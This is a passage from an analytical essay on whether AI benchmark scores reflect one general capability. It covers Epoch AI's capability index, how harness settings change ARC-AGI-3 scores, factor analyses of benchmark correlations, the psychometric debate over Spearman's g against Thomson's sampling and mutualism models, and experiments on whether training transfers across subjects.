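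Principal component analysis needs a complete table of scores, so Epoch AI filled each gap with a weighted average of the scores of the five models whose other results were most similar. This is reasonable, but it assumes that models with similar scores on some tests will have similar scores on the rest, which can make the tests look more closely related than they are. The ECI's formula doesn't need the missing scores, but its result can still be biased if developers publish only the scores that make their models look good. To reduce this risk, Epoch AI runs its own tests and collects results from independent leaderboards, which publish both good and bad results.

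Assuming a single dimension is the choice that matters most to whether capability is discovered. Ho and colleagues say that the assumption is false and that they adopted it for simplicity. The formula still fits fairly well, accounting for 81% of the variation on average on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. But its errors have a pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better.

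The assumption fails more clearly when people take the tests too. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, an independent attempt to rebuild the ECI, adds nine levels of human test-taker, from the average person to committees of experts. Its single-dimension version leaves out benchmarks that people find easy, such as ARC-AGI. A puzzle that most people can solve and most models can't has no single difficulty that suits both groups. Leaving out such tests improves the fit, but Michell objected to the same practice in psychology.

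### The same model with two scores

Evaluators also have to decide how to run each test before they compute any statistics. ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of puzzle games without instructions, so a model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two versions of the software that connects a model to the games. In the standard version, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The other version is adapted to each developer's system, preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves, and condenses the record when a game gets long.

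Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026* that in November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on the version adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% on the standard one. Claude Fable 5.2 did better on the standard version, scoring 79% according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* and 81.2% according to Faisal. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Astra at 100% and Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. These scores are probably from the adapted versions, because the entry for Google's Gemini 4 Argon matches that model's adapted score. If so, which of the two models ranks first depends on the version used.

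Suppose we put these results into the simple formula, with a slope of 1 and a difficulty of 0. Astra's 70.3% gives a capability of 0.9, and Fable's 79% gives 1.3. Astra's 100% has no corresponding capability, because the curve never reaches 100%. Epoch AI therefore counts any score above 99.9% as 99.9%, which would put Astra at 6.9. In a real fit, Astra's results on other benchmarks would keep its estimate lower, and a score near the ceiling is weak evidence of how far above the test a model is.

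Both set-ups are reasonable. ARC Prize says the standard version shows how models compare under identical conditions, while the adapted one shows how well a model does with the features its developer built for it. In July OpenAI had argued in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the standard version held its models back. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, replied that general-purpose settings available to every customer are fair, but software designed for the benchmark is not. His rule permits both of ARC Prize's set-ups.

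Another setting that affects scores is how long a model may think. On the standard version in September, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% at low effort and 62.7% at maximum effort. All these choices affect an index that draws on many sources, and Ho and colleagues note that the outside results they used generally did not come from one consistent set-up.

### Nobody sets the difficulties by hand

The best defence of the ECI is that Epoch AI estimates each benchmark's difficulty and slope from data instead of choosing them. Epoch AI stresses that the fit infers difficulty from the results of models tested on several benchmarks. Anyone who ran the same program on the same table would get the same difficulties and slopes. To make mathematics count for more, Epoch AI would have to change the data or the method, whereas the makers of a hand-weighted average could just raise its weight. The fit also doesn't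 use models' release dates or the computing power that went into them, yet the estimated capability of the best models rises fairly steadily over time.

Ho and colleagues also compared their estimates with METR's time horizon, which is how long a task takes a human if a model can complete it at a given success rate. They fitted a line to about 60% of the models for which they had both figures and tested it on the rest. Their estimates, which combine benchmarks, predicted the time horizon better than a typical benchmark alone. They accounted for 85% of the variation in its logarithm, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks with enough data.

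But a benchmark's slope and difficulty depend on the other benchmarks in the collection. Suppose someone adds a test of an ability that none of the others require, and models' scores on it are unrelated to their other scores. The fit will give this test a slope close to zero, so doing well on it will hardly raise a model's capability score. The low slope doesn't show that the ability is unimportant. If most of the collection had tested that ability, the same procedure would have given those tests steep slopes and the original tests shallow ones.

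Epoch AI shows some of this dependence by re-estimating each model's capability from its mathematics or software tests alone, while keeping the difficulties and slopes from the general fit. A model might get 160 for mathematics and 155 overall. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* also describes a plan to let users who disagree with Epoch AI's choices pick their own benchmarks. Their picks would matter less if most benchmarks ranked the models similarly, and Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories.

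## Do AI models that do well on one test do well on others?

Models that score well on one benchmark usually score well on others. Psychologists call it a positive manifold when every test in a battery correlates positively with every other. Human mental tests also show this pattern, and *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) puts their average correlation at 0.45 to 0.50. The correlations for AI models are usually higher, but most studies pool old models with new ones, which pushes them up. Researchers know much less about how scores correlate among the few leading models that people most want to compare.

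### What the studies found

Most of these studies use factor analysis, which models only the variation that tests share and sets aside the variation specific to a single test. Principal component analysis does not separate the two. The general factor is the single latent variable that accounts for most of the shared variation.

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) ran the first such analysis of language models in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, using 27 tasks and 29 models released between 2020 and early 2023. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. They reported three factors, which they named comprehension (33% of the variation), language modelling, or predicting the next piece of text (31%), and reasoning (17%). Models trained to follow instructions tended to do better on the reasoning factor and worse on language modelling, so a change that helps one ability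 may harm another. But 29 models are few for 27 tasks, and the three factors fitted the data poorly, reaching 0.70 on a common index of fit for which Ilić and Gignac require at least 0.95.

Ilić and Gignac had a much larger sample. In March 2024 they downloaded results for 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and removed near-copies, leaving 591. The correlations among their twelve tests were all positive, from 0.35 to 0.99, with an average of 0.73. A general factor accounted for 66% of the variation, compared with 40 to 50% in people. However, nine of the twelve tests came from MMLU, a single collection of exam questions. Three of these, on law and ethics, health, and miscellaneous knowledge, correlated at 0.98 or 0.99, which makes them practically the same test. Ilić and Gignac acknowledge that such a narrow set of tests may have inflated the general factor.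 They had also expected four groups of abilities beneath the general factor, but that model failed. Their final model has a general factor, a smaller factor for knowledge and reading, and extra links between three pairs of tests, added after seeing the data.

Epoch AI studied a more varied set of 17 benchmarks (15 in its shorter account). It calculated rank correlations between pairs of benchmarks, which compare only the order in which the two benchmarks place the models. The median was 0.73. When Epoch AI sorted the benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other, the median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories, so rankings were almost as similar across categories as within them. Some pairs had only five models in common, which makes their individual correlations unreliable.

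*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed Artificial Analysis results for 156 models on ten benchmarks and found a single factor that accounted for 75% of the variation. Every benchmark correlated with it at more than 0.76. The study also gave ten models visual puzzles that involve completing a pattern of shapes. Scores on these puzzles correlated at only 0.09 with the models' average on standard benchmarks. With ten models, the true correlation could easily lie anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7, so the result does not settle whether visual reasoning is a separate ability or part of the general factor found mostly in text benchmarks.

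*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) uses a snapshot of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard from 6 July 2026. The snapshot contained 96 configurations, each a model at a particular effort setting, with scores on all twelve of the paper's benchmarks. Artificial Analysis had run every test itself in the same way, which removes one source of inconsistency. All the correlations between benchmarks were again positive, averaging 0.79, and the first principal component captured 79% of the variation.

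### One factor or several?

*From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) found eight factors, including long-document comprehension, specialist knowledge and graduate-level reasoning, in the results of 60 models on 44 tasks. Much of the difference between this result and those of the studies that found one factor comes from the rules that researchers use to decide how many factors to keep.

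Maimon and colleagues kept factors with an eigenvalue above 1 and aimed to cover 85% of the variation. Many researchers instead use parallel analysis, in which they keep a factor only if its eigenvalue is larger than the corresponding one in random data of the same size. In Zhu's data, the largest eigenvalue was 9.53, compared with 1.79 in random data. The second was 0.91, compared with 1.57, so Zhu kept only one factor. Under another standard criterion, Zhu would have kept four.

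Maimon and colleagues also defined their eight skills as uncorrelated. Zhu explains that when tests share a strong general factor, this requirement spreads that factor across the separate factors, so none of them can look general. The eight skills are therefore compatible with a general factor. They can still describe models usefully. For example, two models with almost the same rating from human voters, 1322 and 1316, had quite different skills.

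In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) compared several possible structures of ability, using the answers of more than 4,000 openly available AI models to individual questions from six benchmarks. Neither a single ability nor six unrelated ones explained the answers well enough. They preferred a statistical model with a strong general factor and a smaller, separate factor for each benchmark. But when they shuffled the questions at random between benchmarks, the more flexible statistical models still fitted well. A good fit is therefore weak evidence that the smaller factors correspond to the abilities the benchmarks are labelled as testing.

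Epoch AI's principal component analysis suggests what a single number leaves out. The first component captured about half of the variation, a second was borderline in a parallel analysis, and the rest looked like noise. The second component gives positive weights to tests in which a model does office tasks, operates a computer or builds a factory in a video game, and negative weights to tests of vision and to the hardest mathematics problems. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, so Epoch AI named it "Claudiness". It is uncorrelated with the first component by construction, so two models with the same general score can have very different scores on it. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and their successors may not differ in the same way.

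### Models released years apart

Suppose one model from 2023 scores 20 in mathematics and 30 in law, and another scores 30 in mathematics and 20 in law. One model from 2026 scores 80 in mathematics and 90 in law, and another scores 90 in mathematics and 80 in law. Across all four models, the correlation between mathematics and law scores is 0.95. But within each year, the model that is better at mathematics is worse at law. The correlation is high only because models improved in both subjects between 2023 and 2026.

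Epoch AI points out that how closely benchmarks agree in its own data can depend on the range of models they cover. METR's time-horizon results run from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025. Almost any benchmark would rank models so far apart in the same order, whatever it tests. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, and benchmarks are more likely to disagree about models in that narrower range.

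Researchers can correct for this by removing the time trend. For each benchmark, they fit a line that predicts a model's score from its release date, then subtract the predicted score from the actual one. The difference is how much better or worse the model did than expected for its date. They then recalculate the correlations using these differences. In the invented example, we can just subtract each year's average (25 in 2023 and 85 in 2026), and the correlation drops from 0.95 to −1.

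With real models, the correlations weaken but stay positive. Among the 19 models for which Krakauer had complete results on five benchmarks, release date alone accounted for 47% to 72% of the variation in scores on each benchmark. Removing the release-date trend lowered the average correlation from 0.82 to 0.71 and the first component's share from 90% to 77%. Zhu found that the general factor's share of what the tests have in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, though his margin of error is wide enough that the true change could be zero. Zhu also reports that Kearns corrected for model size instead of date, which lowered the average correlation from 0.64 to 0.48.

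If scores follow a bell curve, two tests with a correlation of 0.82 rank two randomly chosen models in the same order 81% of the time. At 0.71 the figure is 75%, and at 0.48 it is 66%. Unrelated tests would give the same order half the time.

Zhu stresses that the time trend isn't noise, because newer models really are better. The uncorrected correlation is the right one for comparing models from any year, but the corrected one is more relevant to someone choosing between two products released this autumn, since they are about the same age.

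### Has the general factor become weaker?

Krakauer argues that the general factor rose, then fell as AI companies started to specialise. He divided models into four generations and ran a separate principal component analysis on each, using scores on MMLU, two mathematics benchmarks and a programming benchmark.

| Release period | Models | Average correlation | Share of first component |
|---|---|---|---|
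| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 onwards | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

On his account, companies in the second period were all building larger models and training them on more data, so the models' abilities rose together. Later they adopted different designs, and some began training models to reason at length, which helped more on some tests than on others.

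The drop to 64% can't support this story by itself, because the last group has only four models. In a sample of four, two unrelated tests typically correlate at around 0.6, positively or negatively, by chance. The first component of four unrelated tests would on average capture at least half of the variation, so 64% is not far from what we would expect if the tests had nothing in common. A strong general factor could also produce this result, since one unusual model can change every correlation in so small a group. Krakauer acknowledges that he could not run a parallel analysis on these four models, and he calls their apparent second factor a descriptive observation. In the two middle generations, where he could run the analysis, it supported only one factor.

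The fall from 92% to 80% has somewhat better support, with eight models in one group and seven in the other. Krakauer attributes it to real differences between models, arguing that there is almost no time trend within a six-month period. But the earlier period lasted thirteen months, more than twice as long as the later one. General improvement during those thirteen months could have raised the correlations, so at least part of the fall may come from how he divided the years.

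Krakauer also reports signs of a trade-off between abilities, but they mostly result from the arithmetic of his method. After he subtracted the general component from each model's scores on five benchmarks, the remaining scores had an average correlation of −0.24. He concludes that gains in one ability come at the expense of another. But if we subtract a student's average mark from each of her marks, any marks above her average must be balanced by others below it. With five tests that count about equally, as Krakauer's do, this alone produces an average correlation of about −0.25.

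The remaining correlations included 0.59 between competition mathematics and difficult science questions, and 0.53 between school arithmetic and programming. These suggest that some models were better at hard reasoning and others at routine step-by-step work, although 19 models are too few to be confident.

### Why the percentages differ

| Study | Models | Tests | Share of variation captured by the largest factor or component |
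|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Benchmarks created since 2023 | About 50% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 configurations | 12 | 79% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

Each percentage depends on the range of models tested, so the figures are not estimates of the same quantity. A wider range raises the percentage. Krakauer's 19 models run from Llama 2 in 2023 to early reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1, and scores rose steeply on all five tests over that period. Differences in size also raise the percentage. Ilić and Gignac's sample included models with around 100 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) and others with more than 100 billion, and larger models tended to score higher on the general factor.

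The size of the general factor also depends on the choice of tests. Similar tests will produce a large one, as with the MMLU questions. Epoch AI's collection includes video, computer use and research-level mathematics, which gives models more ways to differ. The number of tests also sets the minimum share of variation the first component can capture. With five tests the minimum is 20%, even if the tests are unrelated, and with forty it is 2.5%.

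When models are missing scores, researchers must either drop those models or estimate the scores. Krakauer started with 39 models and could use only 19 in his main analysis. Zhu had 421 configurations with enough results to include, but only 96 had scores on every test, because Artificial Analysis had run the newer benchmarks on fewer models. Epoch AI kept more of its sample by estimating the missing scores, which could have raised the correlations.

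Saturation can lower the figure. When most models in a group score close to 100% on a test, the remaining differences are largely due to chance and can't correlate strongly with anything. This particularly affects Krakauer's last generation, because he compared some of the newest models on tests such as MMLU that the best models had almost mastered.

The result depends on the analysis, even with the same leaderboard. Zhu's general factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation the tests share when he treated each effort setting as a separate entry, 90.2% when he kept one entry per model, and 94.5% when he used ranks instead of scores. These choices change the result by more than the difference between most of the studies, so nobody can tell whether the general factor is getting stronger or weaker by comparing percentages across studies.

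### The order of today's leading models

Across all the models ever released, benchmarks broadly agree on the ranking. Almost any set of them would place the leading models of 2026 above GPT-4, and GPT-4 above GPT-2. For models released at about the same time, the evidence supports the weaker claim that a model far ahead of its contemporaries on one test will probably be ahead on most others. Correlations between test scores stay positive after researchers remove the time trend, and Krakauer found a single general factor within each of his two middle generations of models.

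Even a high correlation between two tests is little help in ranking the very best models, because it measures agreement across the whole range of models in a sample, and neighbouring models at the top differ by only a small part of that range. Hardy and colleagues saw this when they re-ranked their 4,000 open models by the general factor after adjusting for who had submitted each model and how it had been trained. The new ranking correlated with the old one at 0.86, and about 90% of the models in the top tenth stayed there, but only one of the about 40 models in the top 1% did.

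That result may exaggerate the problem for leading commercial models. Many entries on the open leaderboard are slight variations of one another, and Hardy and colleagues adjusted for differences between submitters, some of which may reflect real skill in training models. But no comparable study of the leading commercial models exists, and one would be difficult because there are perhaps ten such models at any given time, too few for a reliable factor analysis. Adding older models to enlarge the sample would bring back the time trend. The correlations therefore support placing today's leading models above the rest, but they do not show which leading model is the most capable.

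## Does a common factor show that models have one underlying ability?

A general factor does not by itself show that models have one underlying ability, because very different causes can produce the same correlations. Psychologists have known this since 1916 and still disagree about which causes explain human test scores. For AI models, experiments that change the training can help identify the causes.

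### Spearman's single cause

Spearman's *General Intelligence* (1904) compared how well schoolchildren could tell apart tones, lights and weights with how clever other people judged them to be. At a village school he had three sensory tests and three gradings of cleverness, and the nine correlations between them averaged 0.38. He thought the true figure was higher, because measurement error weakens correlations. The gradings correlated with one another at 0.55 and the sensory tests at 0.25, so to correct for the error he divided 0.38 by √(0.55 × 0.25) and got about 1. He concluded that what the sensory tests have in common is the same as what the gradings have in common.

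From this he proposed a general law that different intellectual activities correlate because they all draw, to varying degrees, on "some common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)". The words in brackets allow for several common causes, but the theory that became famous has a single common cause, usually written *g*, plus a separate ability specific to each test.

Under Spearman's theory, *g* is the only thing two tests share, so the correlation between them should equal the product of their correlations with *g*. If classics correlates with *g* at 0.9, French at 0.8 and mathematics at 0.6, then classics and French should correlate at 0.72, classics and mathematics at 0.54, and French and mathematics at 0.48. In a larger table of this kind, any two columns are proportional. Spearman called this pattern a hierarchy, found it in his data and took it as proof of a general factor.

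Larger collections of tests later contradicted the simple version. In *g, a Statistical Myth*, Shalizi (2007) explains that some correlation between tests remained after researchers accounted for the general factor, *g*. Psychologists responded by adding smaller factors and keeping *g* as the largest.

### Thomson's dice

The psychologist Godfrey Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, attacked the proof itself. He started from a known experiment. If we throw some dice and then rethrow half of them, the totals of all the dice before and after the rethrow correlate at one half, because half the dice are unchanged.

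Thomson designed ten imaginary tests, each scored by adding up certain dice from a set of 145. Of these, 109 dice counted towards only one test, and the other 36 counted towards several, but never more than five. He and his students threw the whole set once for each boy in an imaginary class of 36. He then applied Spearman's criterion, which equals 1 for a perfect hierarchy, and got an average of 1.04. Spearman's correction for sampling error can push the figure above 1. Someone who didn't know that the scores came from dice would have taken them as evidence for a general factor.

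His correlations differed from those of a true one-factor table by only 0.016 on average, and he estimated that an experimenter would need more than a thousand subjects to tell the two apart. He thought the mathematics left open whether general ability exists.

Spearman objected that Thomson had arranged the overlaps between tests by hand. In later versions Thomson left them to chance, and the pattern still appeared.

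### A thousand abilities and no general one

The later version is easy to work through with AI models in place of boys. Suppose every model has 1,000 small abilities, which vary from model to model independently of one another and by the same amount. Each test draws on a random 500 of them, and a model's score is their sum. Two tests will then have about 250 abilities in common. If each ability has a variance of 1, each score has a variance of 500, and the part the two scores share is 250:

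correlation = 250 / √(500 × 500) = 0.5

The overlap varies a little by chance, so most of the correlations will fall between 0.47 and 0.53.

With ten such tests, each row of the correlation matrix has one 1 and nine values of about 0.5, which add up to 5.5. Because every row has the same sum, the first component weights all the tests equally and has an eigenvalue of 5.5, so it captures 5.5 out of 10, or 55%, of the variation. Each of the other nine components captures about 5%. A researcher would see one dominant factor and nine that look like noise. Epoch AI found a slightly smaller first component in its benchmark data, which captured about half of the variation.

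Yet there is no general ability in this example. Each small ability has a one in 1,024 chance of belonging to all ten tests, so we should expect about one of the thousand to do so, and it would supply a five-hundredth of the variance in each score. The data would also pass the check for local independence. A single factor that correlates with every test at 0.71 predicts a correlation of 0.71 × 0.71, or 0.5, between any two tests, which accounts for all of the correlation between them.

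Shalizi ran a less tidy simulation, with 2,766 independent abilities, eleven tests and a thousand imaginary people. Some tests drew on more than twice as many abilities as others. One factor described 48% of the variation, and a standard statistical test gave no sign that a second was needed. Over a thousand repetitions with new overlaps between the tests, one factor described 29% on average. He adds that algebra guarantees some general factor whenever all the correlations are positive. When he set the correlations between five variables to random positive numbers, a single factor described 47% of the variation on average.

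Test designers can strengthen the pattern without meaning to. In one of Shalizi's random examples, a single factor described 56% of the variation. He then dropped the one variable that fitted badly, as a designer might drop a question that seems to measure something else, and the figure rose to 68%.

Some psychologists defend *g* by pointing out that different test batteries give nearly the same general factor. Krakauer cites research in which general factors from independently built batteries correlated at more than 0.95. The invented example produces similar correlations. If two groups each build ten tests, and each test draws on a random half of the same 1,000 abilities, the groups' total scores correlate at about 0.91. With 25 tests each, the correlation is 0.96. The totals agree because each one counts nearly every ability several times. We therefore can't use agreement between batteries,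 which was Regnault's test for thermometers, to determine whether the scores have one cause or a thousand.

### Abilities that help one another

Correlations can also arise between abilities that start out with nothing in common. Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006), compare the mind to a lake. Suppose lakes with cleaner water also tend to have more fish and more kinds of plant. There might be a single hidden quality that makes some lakes better, but biologists have another explanation, which is that the parts of an ecosystem affect one another. In the same way, a child with a good short-term memory finds it easier to develop strategies for solving problems, and good strategies make better use of memory. Van der Maas and colleagues call this mutualism, and they describe the growth of each ability x with an equation from ecology:

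dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

The first part describes an ability that grows at a rate set by aᵢ and levels off at its own limit, Kᵢ. The second part adds the help it gets from every other ability, with Mᵢⱼ as the strength of ability j's influence on ability i. Growth stops when each ability equals its own limit plus the help:

xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

If a person has two abilities that each have a limit of 60 and influence each other with a strength of 0.25, both settle at 80, because 60 + 0.25 × 80 = 80. If another person has limits of 75 and 60, the abilities settle at 96 and 84. The second ability is higher than the first person's, even though its own limit is the same. Across many people whose two limits are unrelated and vary equally, the abilities correlate at 0.47. With ten abilities, a much weaker influence of 0.075 between every pair is enough to make them all correlate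 at 0.5, the same correlation as in the example with a thousand small abilities.

Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017) point out in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* that a mutualism model with equal influences and a one-factor model with equal loadings imply exactly the same pattern of correlations. No analysis of such correlations could therefore distinguish the two models.

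Following people over time can help distinguish mutualism from a single *g*. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* (Kievit and colleagues, 2017) reports on 785 people aged 14 to 25, 566 of whom took the tests twice, about a year and a half apart. Those who started with larger vocabularies improved more in reasoning, and those who started with better reasoning gained more vocabulary. Mutualism predicts this, but the theory of a single *g* does not. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children* (Kievit, Hofman and Nation, 2019) reports the same pattern in 227 children aged six to eight. But neither study tried to raise one ability without the other, so something else, such as better schooling, could have improved both.

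Critics of mutualism argue that if correlations build up as abilities strengthen one another, the correlations should be weak in small children. The psychologist Gilles Gignac found that the general factor was stable from the age of three. Van der Maas and colleagues reply that mutualism does not imply weak correlations in small children.

*Process Overlap Theory* (Kovacs and Conway, 2016) returns to Thomson's idea but replaces his unidentified elements with processes that psychologists have studied, such as those that control attention. Answering a test question usually requires some of these general processes and some that are specific to its subject. According to *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, no single process is necessary for every question on every test. *In Search of the Executive Cognitive Processes Proposed by Process-Overlap Theory* explains that a strong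 subject-specific process can make up for a weak one in the same subject, but nothing can make up for a weak general process.

A general process such as attention can therefore limit performance on many different tasks. Suppose a person has a 50% chance of keeping her attention on a problem. If she does, she has a 90% chance of getting an arithmetic question right and an 80% chance with a vocabulary question, so her overall chances are 45% and 40%. If her chance of staying attentive rises to 80%, the figures become 72% and 64%. Both scores rise even though she has learned no arithmetic or new words. Similarly, losing track of long instructions could make an AI model fail at coding, research and office work, without the shared cause being a lack of general intelligence.

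*What Is IQ?* concludes from process overlap theory that IQ is a formative measure, a summary of many processes rather than the effect of one trait. Some defenders of *g* read the theory differently, as in the 2016 reply *A g Theorist on Why Kovacs and Conway's Process Overlap Theory Amplifies, Not Opposes, g Theory*.

### Is a sum of small abilities a general ability?

Tredoux (2025) defends Spearman by arguing that Thomson never eliminated general intelligence. In Thomson's mature theory, any of the small elements he called "bonds" could in principle contribute to any test. Tredoux says that each bond is therefore a piece of general ability, and calls the whole collection "a gaggle of little gs". The algebra partly supports him. If one test uses a share p of the bonds and another uses a share q, the expected correlation between them is √p × √q. This is Spearman's product rule, with √p and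 √q as the two tests' correlations with *g*.

The example with a thousand abilities also partly supports the defenders. A model's total over the ten tests correlates at 0.95 with the sum of all its small abilities, so the total does measure how much ability the model has altogether. Bartholomew, Allerhand and Deary (2013), in *Measuring mental capacity*, use Thomson's theory in this way to estimate what they call the power or mental capacity of a person's brain. They say that the two theories are statistically indistinguishable but give radically different accounts of how the brain works.

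A single quantity can have many causes. The blogger dynomight (2021), in *Factors of mental and physical abilities*, wrote that the many genes linked to intelligence are evidence against a single number hidden in the brain. A commenter replied that sunlight, friction and chemical reactions can all heat an object, but its temperature has the same effects whichever one heated it. This is a good defence if the causes of *g* feed into one thing that affects every test, but Thomson's small abilities don't. Improving one of them raises scores only on the tests that use it, whereas heating a room raises the reading on every thermometer in it.

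Other objections to Thomson use evidence beyond the correlations. The psychologists Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck pointed out that some very narrow tests are closely related to *g*. Spearman's best example was telling two nearly identical tones apart. On Thomson's theory, a narrow test should draw on few small abilities and so be only weakly related to *g*. Jensen and Eysenck also argued that brain damage sometimes destroys one ability and spares the rest, whereas overlapping abilities should make the harm general. Van der Maas and colleagues doubt that all of these findings are robust. The brain damage evidence is also a problem for a single *g*, unless the damage affects only abilities specific to one kind of test.

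Shalizi allows that general intelligence may exist, but he argues that a common factor is no evidence for it, because the factor would appear either way. He also admits that Thomson's theory fits a single factor too well, because the scores he simulated from it pass a single-factor test that real intelligence test scores fail.

The dispute over whether to call the sum of many small abilities "general" is partly about words, but it affects what we should expect from a new test. The sum predicts results well on any test that samples at random from the same set of abilities. If a new test needs other abilities, the sum may not predict results on it at all, whereas it would if models had one underlying ability.

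### Deep and contingent explanations for AI

Greg Burnham of Epoch AI described two possible reasons why one dimension captures so much of the variation in benchmark scores. In what he calls the "deep" world, a single ability governs how well models do at tasks that look unrelated. Developers can only raise that one ability, and raising it makes a model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and developers have to do unrelated work to improve each one. But customers want models that can do many things, so developers spend money on all of these abilities at once, and the scores rise together.

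Suppose that half the variation in every benchmark score comes from how much a developer spends overall, and the other half from separate decisions about each subject. Any two benchmarks then correlate at 0.5, and ten of them give a first component of 55%. That makes four explanations with the same correlations and the same component, but they predict different things when somebody trains a model to do better on one test alone:

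| Explanation | Why any two tests correlate at 0.5 | Gain on each other test, compared with the gain on the trained one |
|---|---|---|
| One ability (deep) | It supplies half the variation in every score, and chance the rest | The same |
| Overlapping small abilities | Any two tests have half of them in common | Half |
| Mutualism | Each of ten abilities helps the others, with a strength of 0.075 | About a fifth |
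| Separate abilities, shared budget (contingent) | Overall spending supplies half the variation | None |

The second row assumes that training improves each small ability the test uses by the same amount. The exact figures are specific to the invented cases, but the general contrast does not depend on them.

Correlations between benchmarks stay positive after correcting for release dates, but that doesn't settle whether models have one underlying ability. Two companies that release models in the same month can have very different budgets, and the richer one can buy more improvement in every subject. Krakauer also notes that developers train on much the same internet text and optimise their models for the same well-known benchmarks, which could produce correlations without any shared way of reasoning.

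Krakauer tried to separate the explanations by removing the general component from each of two generations of models and comparing the correlations that remained. Four of the six pairs of benchmarks were negatively correlated in both generations, and he took this stability as a sign of real divisions inside the models. But the negative correlations are again mostly a product of the method. Removing the general component from four tests of about equal weight leaves an average correlation of about −0.33, so we should expect most pairs to be negative in both generations under any of the explanations.

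Burnham leans slightly towards the contingent world. Anthropic had concentrated on coding and multi-step tasks, and its models did not turn out to be exceptional at advanced mathematics. He considers this weak evidence and gives more weight to the fact that developers spend heavily on training data for particular industries. Even that is not conclusive, because training in one industry may improve a model's work in others. The history of AI offers examples of both worlds. AlphaGo could beat any human at the board game Go but could do nothing else, while early language models, trained only to predict text from the web, overtook specialised systems at many language tasks.

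If the contingent explanation is right, all capabilities can keep improving, but developers have to spend money on every gain on every benchmark, and progress depends on continued investment. If the deep explanation is right, work on one problem also brings gains on others without extra work.

### What happens when somebody changes the training

Some models have trained on many problems like those in a given benchmark, and others on few. To reduce this difference, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, gave 61 models the same extra training for each benchmark before testing them on it. The 24 benchmarks then agreed much more closely on the ranking, and a single dimension accounted for almost everything in the table of scores.

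This is fairly strong evidence against the pure form of the contingent explanation. If abilities were separate and differed only because developers had invested different amounts in each, equal preparation should have removed the agreement between model rankings on different benchmarks. Instead, largely the same models did better on each benchmark, either because they gained more from the same preparation or because they started with an advantage that it did not remove.

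The experiment is weaker evidence for a single ability, because models within a family differ mainly in size, and larger models tend to learn most things better. The remaining dimension may be size and the amount of general training, both of which a large budget can pay for. The experiment also measures what models can do after practice, whereas indexes such as the ECI score models as released. Two models with the same potential could have very different abilities when released.

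A more direct test is to train a model in one subject and examine it in others. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) did this in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* They first examined more than 20 openly available models that developers had trained to reason. Most that had become good at mathematics did not show similar gains elsewhere, which favours the contingent explanation. But these models differed in many ways besides their mathematics training, so the researchers also ran a controlled experiment in which they trained one model, Qwen3-14B, only on mathematics, using two methods. The improvement carried over well to other subjects when they used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries problems and is rewarded for right answers. After supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate worked solutions, the model often lost general abilities.

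Mathematics training therefore helped or harmed other abilities depending on the method. If the common factor were purely contingent, mathematics training would not help other subjects under either method. If it were purely deep, a model could not get better at mathematics while getting worse at other things. The controlled experiment is good evidence against both extremes, though it covered only one model of modest size.

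Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) compared six kinds of problem in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from a Cross-Domain Perspective*. Models improved readily at mathematics, coding and science when the reinforcement learning used problems from other subjects. They improved little at logic puzzles, simulation or questions about tables unless they were trained on the same kind of problem. The researchers connect the difference to pretraining, the first stage of training, which includes a great deal of mathematics, code and science but little of the other three. Reinforcement learning in one subject may bring out skills that a model already has in another, but do little where the model has few such skills.

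This uneven transfer is moderate evidence for a position between Burnham's two worlds, in which abilities overlap or help one another. But all six subjects have answers that a computer can check, so we can infer little from the results about negotiation or writing.

Developers can also remove training material. Suppose a company trains two versions of a model in the same way, except that the second sees no material about cyberattacks, and the second scores only slightly lower on a hacking test.

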